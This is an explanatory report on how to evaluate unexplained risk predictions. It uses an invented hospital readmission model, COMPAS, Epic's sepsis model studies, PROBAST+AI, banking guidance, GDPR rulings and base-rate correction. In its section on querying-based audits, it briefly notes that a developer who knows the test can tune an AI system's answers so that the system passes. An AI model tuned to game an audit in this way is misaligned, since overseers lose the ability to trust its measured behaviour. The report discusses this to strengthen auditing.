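# Reviewing unexplained numerical predictions before acting on them

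## What can be checked about a number that comes without reasons?

An unexplained prediction is a number about an unknown or future outcome, given without the reasoning behind it. For example, a hospital's software may put a patient's risk of readmission at 30%, a bank may buy a score for the chance that a borrower will default, or an analyst may tell a ministry that a ceasefire has a 60% chance of lasting the year. In this report, the reviewer is the person who did not produce the number but has to decide whether to act on it, and the source is the statistical model, AI system or human forecaster that produced it.

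Such numbers are common in medicine. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that roughly two-thirds of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2025, meaning models that forecast things like whether a patient will get worse or be readmitted. Among those hospitals, 74% had models from the company that supplies their patient-records software, and 68% had models from other outside firms. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 82% of hospitals with predictive AI evaluated at least some of it for accuracy in 2024, and 71% evaluated all or most of their models. Another 15% answered that they did not know. Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and the figures don't show how thorough the evaluations were.

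### An invented case

Suppose a hospital has bought a model that predicts readmissions. For a patient about to go home, the model predicts a 30% risk of readmission within 30 days. The hospital sends a nurse to the home of anyone whose risk is above 20%. It chose that threshold because a visit costs 200, a readmission costs 5,000, and the hospital believes a visit cuts the risk by a fifth. In the population the vendor used to train the model, 20% of patients were readmitted within 30 days, compared with 8% at this hospital.

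Under the hospital's rule, the nurse should visit because the predicted risk of 30% is above the 20% threshold. But the vendor gave no reasons for the prediction, the model comes from a population in which readmission was two and a half times as common, and the "fifth" is a belief that nobody at the hospital has tested. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates what a rule like this combines, namely the predicted risk (30%), the organisation's label for it ("high risk"), the decision (a visit) and the outcome (whether the patient is readmitted). Even if the 30% were correct, it would not show that a visit helps.

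### Where such numbers come from

Rudin (2018) points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a model can be a black box because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. Disclosing the model would end the secrecy but would do very little to make a complicated model easier to understand.

The best-known proprietary score is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts and corrections departments use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its report shows three bars on a scale of one to ten, and the company does not disclose how it calculates them. Rudin notes that COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current crime, and suspects that many judges do not know this. Reviewers who do not know what a score includes cannot tell whether to adjust it for facts they know. For example,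 the ward sister may know that the patient lives alone. Raising the 30% would count that fact twice if the model already includes it, but leaving the 30% unchanged would ignore the fact if the model does not.

If the model is too complex to follow, as a large neural network is, the hospital could have every parameter and still be unable to explain the 30%. Developers often add an "explanation" generated by a second, simpler model. Rudin objects that the second model only approximates the first and may rely on quite different features, and would rather call its output a summary of predictions. That seems right, so a number that comes with this kind of explanation is still an unexplained prediction.

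When a human forecaster gives a bare probability, the reasoning behind it exists, perhaps in a form the forecaster could write down, but the reviewer does not have it. The forecaster also remembers the last answer they gave and may have motives for skewing the next one.

General-purpose AI systems will give a probability for almost any question, including questions on which nobody has scored their accuracy. They will also write out reasons on request, but those reasons may not describe what produced the number. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other US bank supervisors, covers statistical models and conventional machine learning but excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

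### Ranking well and being right

The table below illustrates four terms that describe how good a source's numbers are. Its counts, also invented, cover 1,000 patients from the vendor's training population. Source A is the hospital's model, and Source B is a rival that gives every patient half of A's figure.

| Risk from source A | Risk from source B | Patients | Readmitted | Not readmitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
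| 10% | 5% | 600 | 60 | 540 |
| 30% | 15% | 300 | 90 | 210 |
| 50% | 25% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| All patients | | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |

The **base rate** is the share of a population in which the outcome occurs: 200 in 1,000, or 20%.

**Calibration** is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A gave 300 patients a 30% chance of coming back, and 90 of them did, so A is calibrated here. B gave the same patients a 15% chance, half the observed rate.

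**Discrimination** is how well a source ranks cases with the outcome above cases without it. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). In a random pair of one patient who came back and one who did not, the AUROC is the probability that the source gave the higher risk to the one who came back, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table contains 200 × 800 = 160,000 such pairs. The readmitted patient has the higher risk in 86,100 of them and the two tie in 53,800, so the AUROC is (86,100 + 26,900) / 160,000, or about 0.71. B has the same AUROC, because halving every figure doesn't change the order of the patients.

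**Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged cases that turn out to have the outcome. With a threshold of 20%, A flags 400 patients, of whom 140 (35%) are readmitted, while B flags only the top 100, of whom 50 (50%) are readmitted. B looks better on this measure even though its probabilities are all wrong, and a hospital that followed B would miss 90 of the readmitted patients whom A would have flagged.

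Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) give an extreme example in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, using a real model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUROC was 0.91 in a test on 894 women. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. Conversely, a source that gave every patient in the table 20% would be calibrated but have an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance at telling patients apart.

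Models in use can have similar AUROCs and still differ in calibration. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that other researchers had tested on 2 million UK patients. QRISK2-2011 had an AUROC of 0.771 and good calibration, while NICE Framingham had an AUROC of 0.776 and overestimated risk. At the traditional threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206. A buyer who went by the AUROC would have picked NICE Framingham and treated almost twice as many men. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, five models for deep vein thrombosis (a clot in a deep vein) had AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.84. But one model overestimated the risk over part of the range, another underestimated it, and individual patients got different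 risks depending on the model.

### What each level of access allows

A reviewer who has only the number can do little more than check whether it is a probability and how far it is from the local base rate. A COMPAS score of seven, for example, is not a 70% chance of anything. The patient's 30% is nearly four times her hospital's 8%. Some patients really are that ill, so the gap doesn't prove an error, but it is a reason to seek more information. If the reviewer can also see the inputs, rechecking them takes little effort and is probably underrated. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, by Rudin's count. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, independently of one another, about 73% of assessments contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

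Documents about the source can show where the number comes from. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin Supreme Court case about the use of COMPAS in sentencing, the defence's expert had testified that the sentencing court did not know whether the tool compared the defendant with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. One page from the vendor could have answered that question. For the invented hospital, the same kind of page would give the 20% base rate, which reviewers would need in order to notice the mismatch with 8% and correct for it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls this "outside-the-box" access and includes methods, code, training data and the developer's own test results in it.

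Cen and Alur (2024), however, argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an account of how a model was made cannot establish what it does, because the same training data or procedure can yield many models that behave differently. Performance reports also tend to give the easier measure, discrimination, rather than a comparison of estimated and observed risks. In *Prognostic models predicting clinical outcomes in patients diagnosed with visceral leishmaniasis*, a review of models for a parasitic disease, every model had a discrimination figure, but the reviewers could compare estimated with observed risks for only one score.

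A record of past predictions and their outcomes is more useful than the documents, because only outcomes can show whether events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. From such a record, the reviewer can compute everything in the table above, whatever the source of the predictions. Under the Federal Reserve's advisory guidance, a bank should compare a vendor model's outputs with what happened, even if the vendor withholds its code, data and method. The guidance recommends the same comparison for models that rely heavily on expert judgement, and a reviewer can also apply it to a lone human forecaster. The reviewer can also use the record to check whether a simpler model predicts as well. Rudin reports that a three-rule model using only age and number of past crimes predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS does.

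The record has to be long, though. For a precise calibration curve, the 2019 paper by Van Calster and colleagues cites a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without. The record also has to be undistorted, which is harder because, as Raji and colleagues stress, past decisions alter past outcomes. If nurses visited the high-risk patients and the visits worked, fewer of those patients came back, and a model that was right about their risk without a visit will seem to have overestimated it.

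A reviewer who can put further questions to the source can test cases that have not arisen. The hospital can enter the same patient twice to see whether the predicted risk stays the same, or enter her again as ten years older to see whether it changes as it should. Cen and Alur regard this kind of querying as the minimum for a meaningful audit, since it yields evidence about the model actually in use. Casper and colleagues consider it insufficient because there are too many possible inputs to cover, the results depend on which questions the auditor thinks of, and a developer who knows the test can tune the answers. The two papers partly agree, since Cen and Alur concede that querying has blind spots and often needs a supplement. Where they conflict, Casper and colleagues have the stronger argument. Cen and Alur hold that the results of querying an AI system are guaranteed to match its behaviour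 in practice, but a developer who tunes for the test breaks that guarantee. The difficulty is more obvious with people, and Cen and Alur observe that members of a hiring panel can misreport what they would do.

Querying has a more basic limit for predictions, because even a thousand answers would show only how the source responds to patients, not whether any of those patients come back. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have access to the model's parameters and internal activity as well. Few hospitals could get that access from a vendor, and it would not show whether patients come back either.

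### What the reviewer can do

The reviewer can act on the number, act on it with limits, check further, or decline to use it.

Acting on the prediction means sending the nurse as though the 30% were right. Even on thin evidence, that can be reasonable if the action costs little and does no harm; an unnecessary visit wastes 200. A wrong prison sentence does serious harm, and the Wisconsin court limited how judges may use COMPAS scores. They may consider a score but not treat it as the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. It is doubtful that this restrains judges much. The sentencing court in the case maintained that it would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Nobody can test that claim, and it leaves the score's purpose unclear. The Federal Reserve is more concrete. It lets banks with an urgent need use a model before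 validation is complete, provided that they take more care over its limitations, for instance by restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The hospital could likewise spend three months following the model only when a ward doctor agrees, and log every outcome.

Further checking makes sense only if the result could change the decision and would come in time. A study of last year's discharges takes weeks, and this patient goes home today, so the hospital may well have to decide her case without the study and start it for later patients.

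A reviewer who rejects the number still has to decide what to do. Van Calster and colleagues (2024) use the term "default decision" for what one would do without any predictive information. Here the default might be to visit nobody or to visit everybody, and either could be worse than following a model whose probabilities are too high.

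## What does the number claim, and what does it assume?

To test whether the patient's 30% is right, the reviewer first has to know exactly what it predicts. "A 30% risk of readmission" leaves most of that out. The full claim might be that of every 100 discharges whose records look like hers on the day she leaves, about 30 lead to an unplanned stay in any hospital within 30 days, provided the patients get the aftercare that was usual where the vendor collected its data. The vendor could have meant something different by almost any part of that claim, and the reviewer couldn't tell from the 30% on the screen.

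### What the reviewer has to recover

A reviewer can start with the outcome, because "readmission" may or may not include planned returns (for chemotherapy, say) and returns to other hospitals. If the vendor counted returns to any hospital, while the hospital's 8% covers only returns to its own wards, part of the gap between 20% and 8% would come from the difference in counting, and the two groups of patients might be more alike than they seem.

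The outcome in the data is also often a proxy for something harder to measure. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the best-known case, a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to find patients with complex needs and give them extra help. The algorithm predicted health-care costs, but the health systems read its score as a measure of illness. Unequal access to care kept spending on Black patients down, so at any given score they were considerably sicker than White patients. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Testing such a score against actual costs would not reveal the problem, because the score can predict costs very accurately. The reviewer has to find out what the score predicts and compare that with what the organisation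 wants to know.

The time horizon matters almost as much. If the vendor's 30% covered 90 days and patients returned at a steady rate, the 30-day risk would be only about 11% (1 − 0.7^(1/3)), well below the hospital's 20% threshold. Returns are probably more frequent in the first weeks, which would make the 30-day risk somewhat higher, but a 90-day risk still isn't directly comparable with a threshold the hospital set for 30 days.

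A readmission rate also depends on whether it counts patients or discharges. Suppose 90 of 100 patients go home once and stay there. The other 10 go home three times each, returning within 30 days after the first two discharges but not after the last. The readmission rate is 10% of patients (10 of 100) but 17% of discharges (20 of 120). Both are correct, and a model built on one will seem miscalibrated to a hospital that uses the other.

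Some scores, like those from COMPAS, are not probabilities. The sepsis model described below scores patients from 0 to 100. In its current version, a higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 25 does not mean a 25% chance of sepsis.

The reviewer also needs to know which inputs existed at the moment of prediction. Developers usually build and test a model on old records, which include facts entered after the prediction would have been due. A readmission model might rely on diagnosis codes that clerks finalise a week after discharge. It would do well in the vendor's test and worse on the ward, where those codes are missing or provisional. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* calls this an information leak and gives another example. If researchers number the patients from a mostly positive source before those from a mostly negative one, a model can learn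 that a low patient number means a positive case.

Last, every predicted risk assumes some level of care. If the vendor's client hospitals phoned every patient two days after discharge, the 30% is the risk for patients who get a call, and a hospital that makes no calls should expect a higher risk. A visit may also add little for patients who already get a call. Reviewers seldom ask about the assumed level of care, perhaps because data sheets have no obvious place for it.

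### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and treatment works better the earlier it starts. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of patient-records software, sells hospitals a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis throughout a stay. Nearly every assumption above has caused problems in tests of this model.

Epic released version 1 in 2018. It is a penalised logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of inputs into a score. The fitting method keeps the weights small to avoid fitting chance patterns. Epic built the model on pooled data from three unnamed health-care organisations. The inputs included antibiotics. Hospitals chose their own alert threshold, and Epic suggested a score between 5 and 8 out of 100.

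Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so an antibiotic order is a good clue to it. But a score that uses these orders can look more useful in a test than it is. For example, a doctor notices a fever and low blood pressure at noon, suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics. The order enters the record and the score goes up. At three o'clock the laboratory results arrive and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A researcher who later compares the score with the time of onset counts a successful warning up to three hours early, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis and learned nothing from the alert.

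Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of version 1's performance came from situations of this kind. For 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis, they used the highest score each stay had reached by a cutoff time, then repeated the analysis with earlier cutoffs. In the last row of the table, the cutoff is the first order that suggested a doctor was already thinking of sepsis, which could be for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that the model flagged, here with a score of 6 or more.

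| Scores counted | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the first suggestive order as well | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is no better than chance. In 85% of the sepsis cases, an order came before the patient met the criteria, so the last row describes the usual situation. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that the team suspected some of the model's inputs reflect doctors' own suspicions of sepsis, perhaps unintentionally.

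The antibiotics probably don't explain the whole drop. Fewer test results are available early in a stay, so any model would do worse then. To check, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no doctors' orders in it. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Version 1's fell further, by 0.15 compared with 0.09, which is consistent with the suspicion about antibiotics but doesn't prove it. Epic replied that other organisations had found benefits from the model, including 44% lower odds of death from sepsis, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*. That would matter more to patients than any AUROC if it held up, but it is a result of hospitals using the alerts and doesn't show whether the score detected sepsis before doctors suspected it.

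Version 2 followed in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, uses 66 features that Epic drew from 900 candidate variables, and produces a new score every 15 minutes. Hospitals can have it retuned on data from their own past patients. Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 by August 2025, and that more than 100 organisations still used version 1 (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). A reviewer who reads about "the Epic model" therefore needs to check which version is meant.

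The outcome changed between versions too. Version 2 predicts sepsis as defined by an international consensus called Sepsis-3. Epic explained in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* that this definition did not exist when it developed its first model. To apply the definition to records, researchers look for a culture order and antibiotics together with a decline in organ function, so the label depends on what doctors did. If nobody recognises and treats a patient's sepsis, the patient is labelled as not having it, and a correct alert counts as a false alarm.

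It is harder to say whether version 2 still relies on doctors' suspicions. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists medication administration among the model's features, but a hospital would have to ask which medications. The results do look better than version 1's. When Wong and colleagues counted only the scores from before the first order suggesting that a doctor suspected sepsis, the AUROC at their four sites fell by no more than 0.03.

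### One model with AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.62

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Tufts Medical Center, reports a test of version 2 on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 of them, or 3.3%. The model ran silently, with no clinician seeing its scores, so it could not have changed what the doctors did. The researchers evaluated the same scores on the same patients in two ways.

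In the stay-level test, which is common in the medical literature, each stay gets one score. This is the highest score in the eight hours before onset if the patient developed sepsis, and the highest score in the whole stay otherwise. The AUROC on this test was 0.86.

In the prediction-level test, at every hour from the second onwards, the researchers took the highest score of the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They calculated the AUROC for each hour. The average, with more weight given to hours with more patients, was 0.62.

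A hypothetical patient shows how the stay-level test inflates the result. He develops sepsis in hour 60 of his stay, and his score crosses the alert threshold of 25 in hours 5, 20, 51 and 58. The stay-level test covers only hours 52 to 60, so it counts the alert in hour 58 as a success and leaves out the other three. The prediction-level test counts those three as false alarms, because sepsis did not follow any of them within eight hours. Staff would still have had to respond to each one. A doctor treating him in hour 5 could not have known that only hours 52 to 60 would count, because the researchers chose that window after learning when he developed sepsis.

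Taking the highest score also helps the model's result. At one score every 15 minutes, eight hours contain 32 scores, and a single high one is enough to count as a success. Patients without sepsis often had fewer chances to produce a false alarm, since half of their stays lasted 4.7 hours or less, time for about 19 scores. A quarter of their stays lasted more than 30 hours, and for those, taking the highest score counts against the model. But Tuttle and colleagues conclude that the net effect is to make the model look better than it is, and that the resulting AUROC doesn't correspond to any decision a clinician faces.

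The difference is clearer when counted in false alerts. In the stay-level test, 14.5% of flagged stays involved sepsis, or about six false alerts for every true one. In the prediction-level test, 4% of alerts were correct, or 24 false alerts for every true one. Many hospitals mute an alert for some hours after it fires, and when the researchers simulated eight hours of muting, the AUROC fell to 0.53. This can happen because a false alert can mute a correct one that follows it. For the invented patient, the false alert in hour 51 would have muted the correct one in hour 58.

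The AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.62 come from different tests, and the lower one does not show that the higher one is wrong. The prediction-level test compared patients only with others at the same hour of their stay, so the model gained nothing from giving its highest scores early, even though most sepsis began in the first 12 hours. The hospitals also used the general version of the model, without local retuning. Wong and colleagues, who tested retuned versions, found gaps of only 0.04 to 0.07 between their stay-level and 12-hour prediction-level AUROCs. Tuttle and colleagues themselves say that neither method settles the matter and that the choice depends on the use. A hospital that wants a daily watch list can reasonably use the stay-level AUROC, while one that wants to page a nurse at each alert should use the prediction-level AUROC. For either use, the reviewer needs to know the unit and the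 window to interpret an AUROC for a model that keeps updating its score.

### A checklist for the assumptions

Reviewers can draw these questions from *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a tool for appraising health care prediction models developed with regression or machine learning. The team built it from an earlier version, three rounds of surveys among researchers and other users, and a consensus meeting.

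The tool assesses how well a model was developed separately from how far its tests can be trusted. Sixteen questions about development lead to a quality rating. Eighteen questions about evaluation lead to a rating of the risk of bias, meaning the risk that the reported performance is systematically too high or too low. A well-made model can still be tested badly, and a good test of a badly made model may reliably show that it performs poorly.

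Both sets of questions cover four domains: participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. The first three contain the same 11 questions in both sets. Asking two of these would have exposed many of the problems with sepsis models. One is whether the predictors were available when the model was meant to be used, and the other is whether the people who determined the outcome did so without knowing the predictors. The analysis domain adds five questions for development and seven for evaluation, on topics such as sample size, missing data and whether data used to build the model leaked into the test.

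Assessors answer each question with yes, probably yes, probably no, no, no information or, where appropriate, not applicable. They then rate the concern in each domain as low, high or unclear. A single "no" indicates a possible problem but does not automatically make the rating high, so two careful assessors could disagree.

In the first three domains, the assessor separately rates applicability, which is whether the patients, predictors and outcome match the intended use. A model can do well on every other question and still be meant for different patients.

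The invented hospital might get this far with the vendor's documents:

| What the hospital checks | What it finds | Answer or rating |
|---|---|---|
| Did the vendor define and assess the outcome appropriately? | It counted unplanned admissions to any hospital within 30 days of each discharge. The hospital's 8% counts the same thing. | Yes |
| Were the predictors available at the time of use? | The vendor lists "diagnoses" but does not say when clerks record them. | No information |
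| Did the evaluation go beyond the data that the vendor built the model on? | The vendor's counts all come from the training population. | No |
| Do the patients match the intended use? | 20% were readmitted there, 8% here. | High concern |

The first answer rules out one harmless explanation for the gap between 20% and 8%, since both figures count the same thing. The third makes the vendor's counts less reassuring. In those counts, 90 of the 300 patients with a 30% risk came back, exactly as predicted. But Moons and colleagues call performance on the development data "apparent performance", and it tends to be too good because a model fits some of the chance patterns in that data. They allow an assessor to be more lenient if the developers had a large dataset and also tested the model by splitting or resampling the data. The hospital has no sign that the vendor did so.

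None of this produces a corrected risk. High concern about applicability is a reason for the hospital to distrust the 30% until it has compared the model with its own patients, but it doesn't show whether the right figure is 12% or 25%.

### What to ask the supplier

Suppliers tend to answer general questions with general assurances. McNemar reported in *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics* that researchers at Michigan found an AUROC of 0.63 for version 1 of the sepsis model in 2021, while Epic's information sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83. Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons why Epic's results differed from outside tests, including the antibiotics, testing against non-clinical outcomes, and a model that did not generalize well to other hospitals. A buyer could not have guessed any of these reasons from Epic's range alone.

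It is better to ask for things that the vendor must look up. The hospital could ask for the exact rule the vendor used to count a patient as readmitted, a list of the inputs with the time each enters the record, and the number of patients and readmissions in the test. It should ask whether the 30% is a probability and, if so, request a table of predicted and observed risks. It should also ask what follow-up the patients in the training population received. The most useful request may be for one complete, anonymous test case, with the times of the score, every input and the outcome. A reviewer could then check, without statistics, whether any input came after the score, which would mean the test was flawed.

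Banks have had official advice on such requests for years. The Federal Reserve's guidance of April 2026 (SR 26-2), which replaced a letter from 2011, calls for "effective challenge": critical analysis of a model by people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. The last condition is easy to overlook. In the invented hospital, the ward sister may see the problem but lacks the authority to change the threshold. The manager who bought the model has that authority, but also has a reason not to look closely for faults.

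A bank that buys a model should compare its outputs with what happened. It should also learn about the model's design, development data and performance, even if the vendor keeps the code and the data itself secret. The guidance also warns that a sound and accurate model can still carry high risk if a bank misapplies it, which is the banking equivalent of a poor applicability rating.

The guidance contains no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not cover generative and agentic AI, so each bank has to work out its own controls for those. It is addressed to banks, so a vendor that won't answer questions risks only losing the sale under it.

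### What the law gives the person who was scored

European law gives some rights to the person the number describes. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had judged her insufficiently creditworthy. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), an academic blog post, reports that her credit score was actually good. The agency had told her the score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but claimed that trade secrecy excused it from saying more. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not told her enough. The city of Vienna then declined to enforce that decision, and a second Austrian court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the agency had to tell her.

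The EU court ruled that the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her personal data it used and how (press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). One suitable way might be to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Giving her only the algorithm would not be enough, because it is not sufficiently concise or intelligible. If the agency believes that an answer would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law may not rule out access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

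The right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, and applies only to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An earlier ruling, *SCHUFA*, extended this to the score itself where another company "draws strongly" on it to decide on a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. A nurse's visit probably wouldn't qualify. More importantly, the right belongs to the customer, so the phone company that relied on the score can't use it. If the customer learned that another address would have changed the result, she could check her address and contest its use, but she still wouldn't know how many people with her score fail to pay, which is what a reviewer would most like to know.

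### If the supplier refuses

If the vendor won't answer any questions, the hospital can still work around some of the missing information by recording the model's scores for new patients at discharge and counting readmissions over the next 30 days, using its own definition. This will show whether about 30% of patients with a 30% score are readmitted. New patients can't have been in the vendor's training data, and if the hospital saves each score before the patient goes home, data that arrives later can't make the model look more accurate than it is.

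The hospital won't learn why the scores are wrong, if they are. Suppose patients with a 30% score come back only 12% of the time. The vendor's patients may have been sicker in ways the model doesn't measure, or had worse aftercare, or the model may depend on diagnosis codes that arrive too late at the hospital. The hospital could adjust the scores to fit its own record without knowing which explanation is true. But it couldn't tell whether the adjustment would still work if its clerks began entering codes faster or slower, or if the vendor updated the model without notice.

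Some refusals to disclose are more suspicious than others. A vendor has an obvious commercial reason to keep its weights secret, but much less reason to hide what it counted as a readmission. A reviewer who can't get that definition should probably treat the score as a ranking of unknown quality rather than as a 30% risk.

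## Does the number hold for the cases it is being applied to?

Even if the vendor answers every question and the 30% is correct for the vendor's own patients, it may not be correct for the hospital's patients, whose base rate is 8% instead of 20%. Whether it is depends on why the two rates differ.

### Three ways that populations differ

The hospital may have a different mix of cases from the vendor's clients. For example, it may discharge fewer frail patients, even though a frail patient with a given record is equally likely to come back in either place. The model's risks then stay calibrated, because each kind of patient still comes back at the predicted rate. Its ranking can get better or worse. Very sick patients are easy to tell from very healthy ones, so the AUROC tends to be higher where risks vary widely and lower where most patients have similar risks.

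The hospital may instead differ only in its base rate. Its readmitted patients would have the same spread of ages, diagnoses and test results as the vendor's readmitted patients, and its other patients would match the vendor's other patients, but a smaller share would be readmitted. The model would still rank patients equally well, since the AUROC doesn't depend on how many patients are in each group. Calibration would fail, because at every score there would be fewer readmitted patients for each one who stays at home.

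The relation between the inputs and the outcome can also change. Better aftercare, for example, could mean that a patient with exactly the same record now has a different risk. Both calibration and ranking may then fail, and the two base rates aren't enough to work out by how much.

The results for the mix and the base rate are proven, and van Amsterdam (2024) connects them to cause and effect in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*. In a prognosis, inputs such as age and existing illness help cause the outcome. Places differ in how common those causes are (the mix), so he expects calibration to hold and the AUROC to vary. In a diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms, and places differ in how common the disease is (the base rate), so he expects the AUROC to hold and calibration to vary.

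He checked this on 1,170 validation studies of 342 cardiovascular models. The variance of the change in AUROC between the original study and the later test was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, consistent with his prediction. But only 16 of the studies concerned diagnostic models. The data also had no calibration figures, so he could not use it to test his claim about calibration. He also concedes that many real models mix causes with symptoms.

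Calibration is guaranteed to hold at a new hospital only if the model is right about every kind of patient and the hospital has no kind that was missing from the training data. A model that overestimates risk for frail patients and underestimates it for others can be right on average at the vendor's hospitals but wrong on average at a hospital with a different mix. A vendor may also advertise that both the AUROC and the calibration stayed the same at a second site. On van Amsterdam's argument, this is weak evidence that the model will work elsewhere, because the two sites probably had much the same patients.

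### Correcting for the base rate

If the outcome groups look the same in both places, the hospital can correct the 30% with a short calculation. It uses odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. By Bayes' theorem, the patient's odds in the vendor's population are the base-rate odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common records like hers are among readmitted patients than among the rest:

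stated odds = training base-rate odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio depends only on what each outcome group looks like, so it is the same at the hospital:

corrected odds = target base-rate odds × likelihood ratio

The hospital doesn't know the likelihood ratio, but dividing the second equation by the first removes it:

corrected odds = stated odds × (target base-rate odds ÷ training base-rate odds)

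The stated odds are 0.30/0.70 = 0.429. The base-rate odds are 0.08/0.92 = 0.087 at the hospital and 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 in the training population, so the ratio of hospital to training odds is 0.348. The corrected odds are 0.429 × 0.348 = 0.149, and 0.149/1.149 gives a probability of about 13%. That is below the hospital's 20% threshold, so the nurse would not visit.

The correction doesn't remove errors in the model's original probabilities. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that an error in the log odds stays the same size after the correction. If the vendor's odds were twice what they should have been, the 30% should have been about 18%, and the 13% should be about 7%. According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), many models give overconfident probabilities, which need calibrating before this kind of correction.

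A bigger problem is that 13% is right only if the outcome groups look the same. If only the mix of cases differs, 30% is still right and the correction introduces an error. The table shows 10,000 invented discharges under each explanation. For the mix alone to bring the base rate down to 8%, the hospital must have many patients at lower risk than any in the vendor's counts, where the lowest figure was 10%. In the table, these patients have a 5% risk, and the model is right about them too.

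| Stated risk | Patients, if only the mix differs | Readmitted | Patients, if only the base rate differs | Readmitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8,000 | 400 (5%) | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 1,200 | 120 (10%) | 6,450 | 240 (4%) |
| 30% | 600 | 180 (30%) | 2,775 | 360 (13%) |
| 50% | 200 | 100 (50%) | 775 | 200 (26%) |
| All | 10,000 | 800 (8%) | 10,000 | 800 (8%) |

Both versions of the hospital have the same base rate, but patients with a stated risk of 30% come back 30% of the time in one and 13% of the time in the other. Knowing the two base rates is therefore not enough to decide whether the nurse should visit.

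The hospital can get a hint before anyone is readmitted by averaging the model's stated risks for all local patients over a few weeks of discharges. The average should be near 8% if only the mix differs, and near 19% if only the base rate differs, because the model still gives risks suited to the vendor's population. A changed relation could produce either average, so for proof the hospital has to count readmissions among dozens of patients with scores near 30%.

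Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker described a more formal version of this check over twenty years ago in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. Their method estimates an unknown base rate from the scores alone. It corrects every score using a guess at the new base rate, takes the average of the corrected scores as the next guess, and repeats until the guesses converge. They tested it on artificial data with a neural network trained on equal numbers of two classes. Their statistical test for a changed base rate detected every change in all ten runs and gave no false alarms when the rate had stayed at 50%. When the true rate was 10%, the estimate averaged 14.7%, and correcting the scores raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%.

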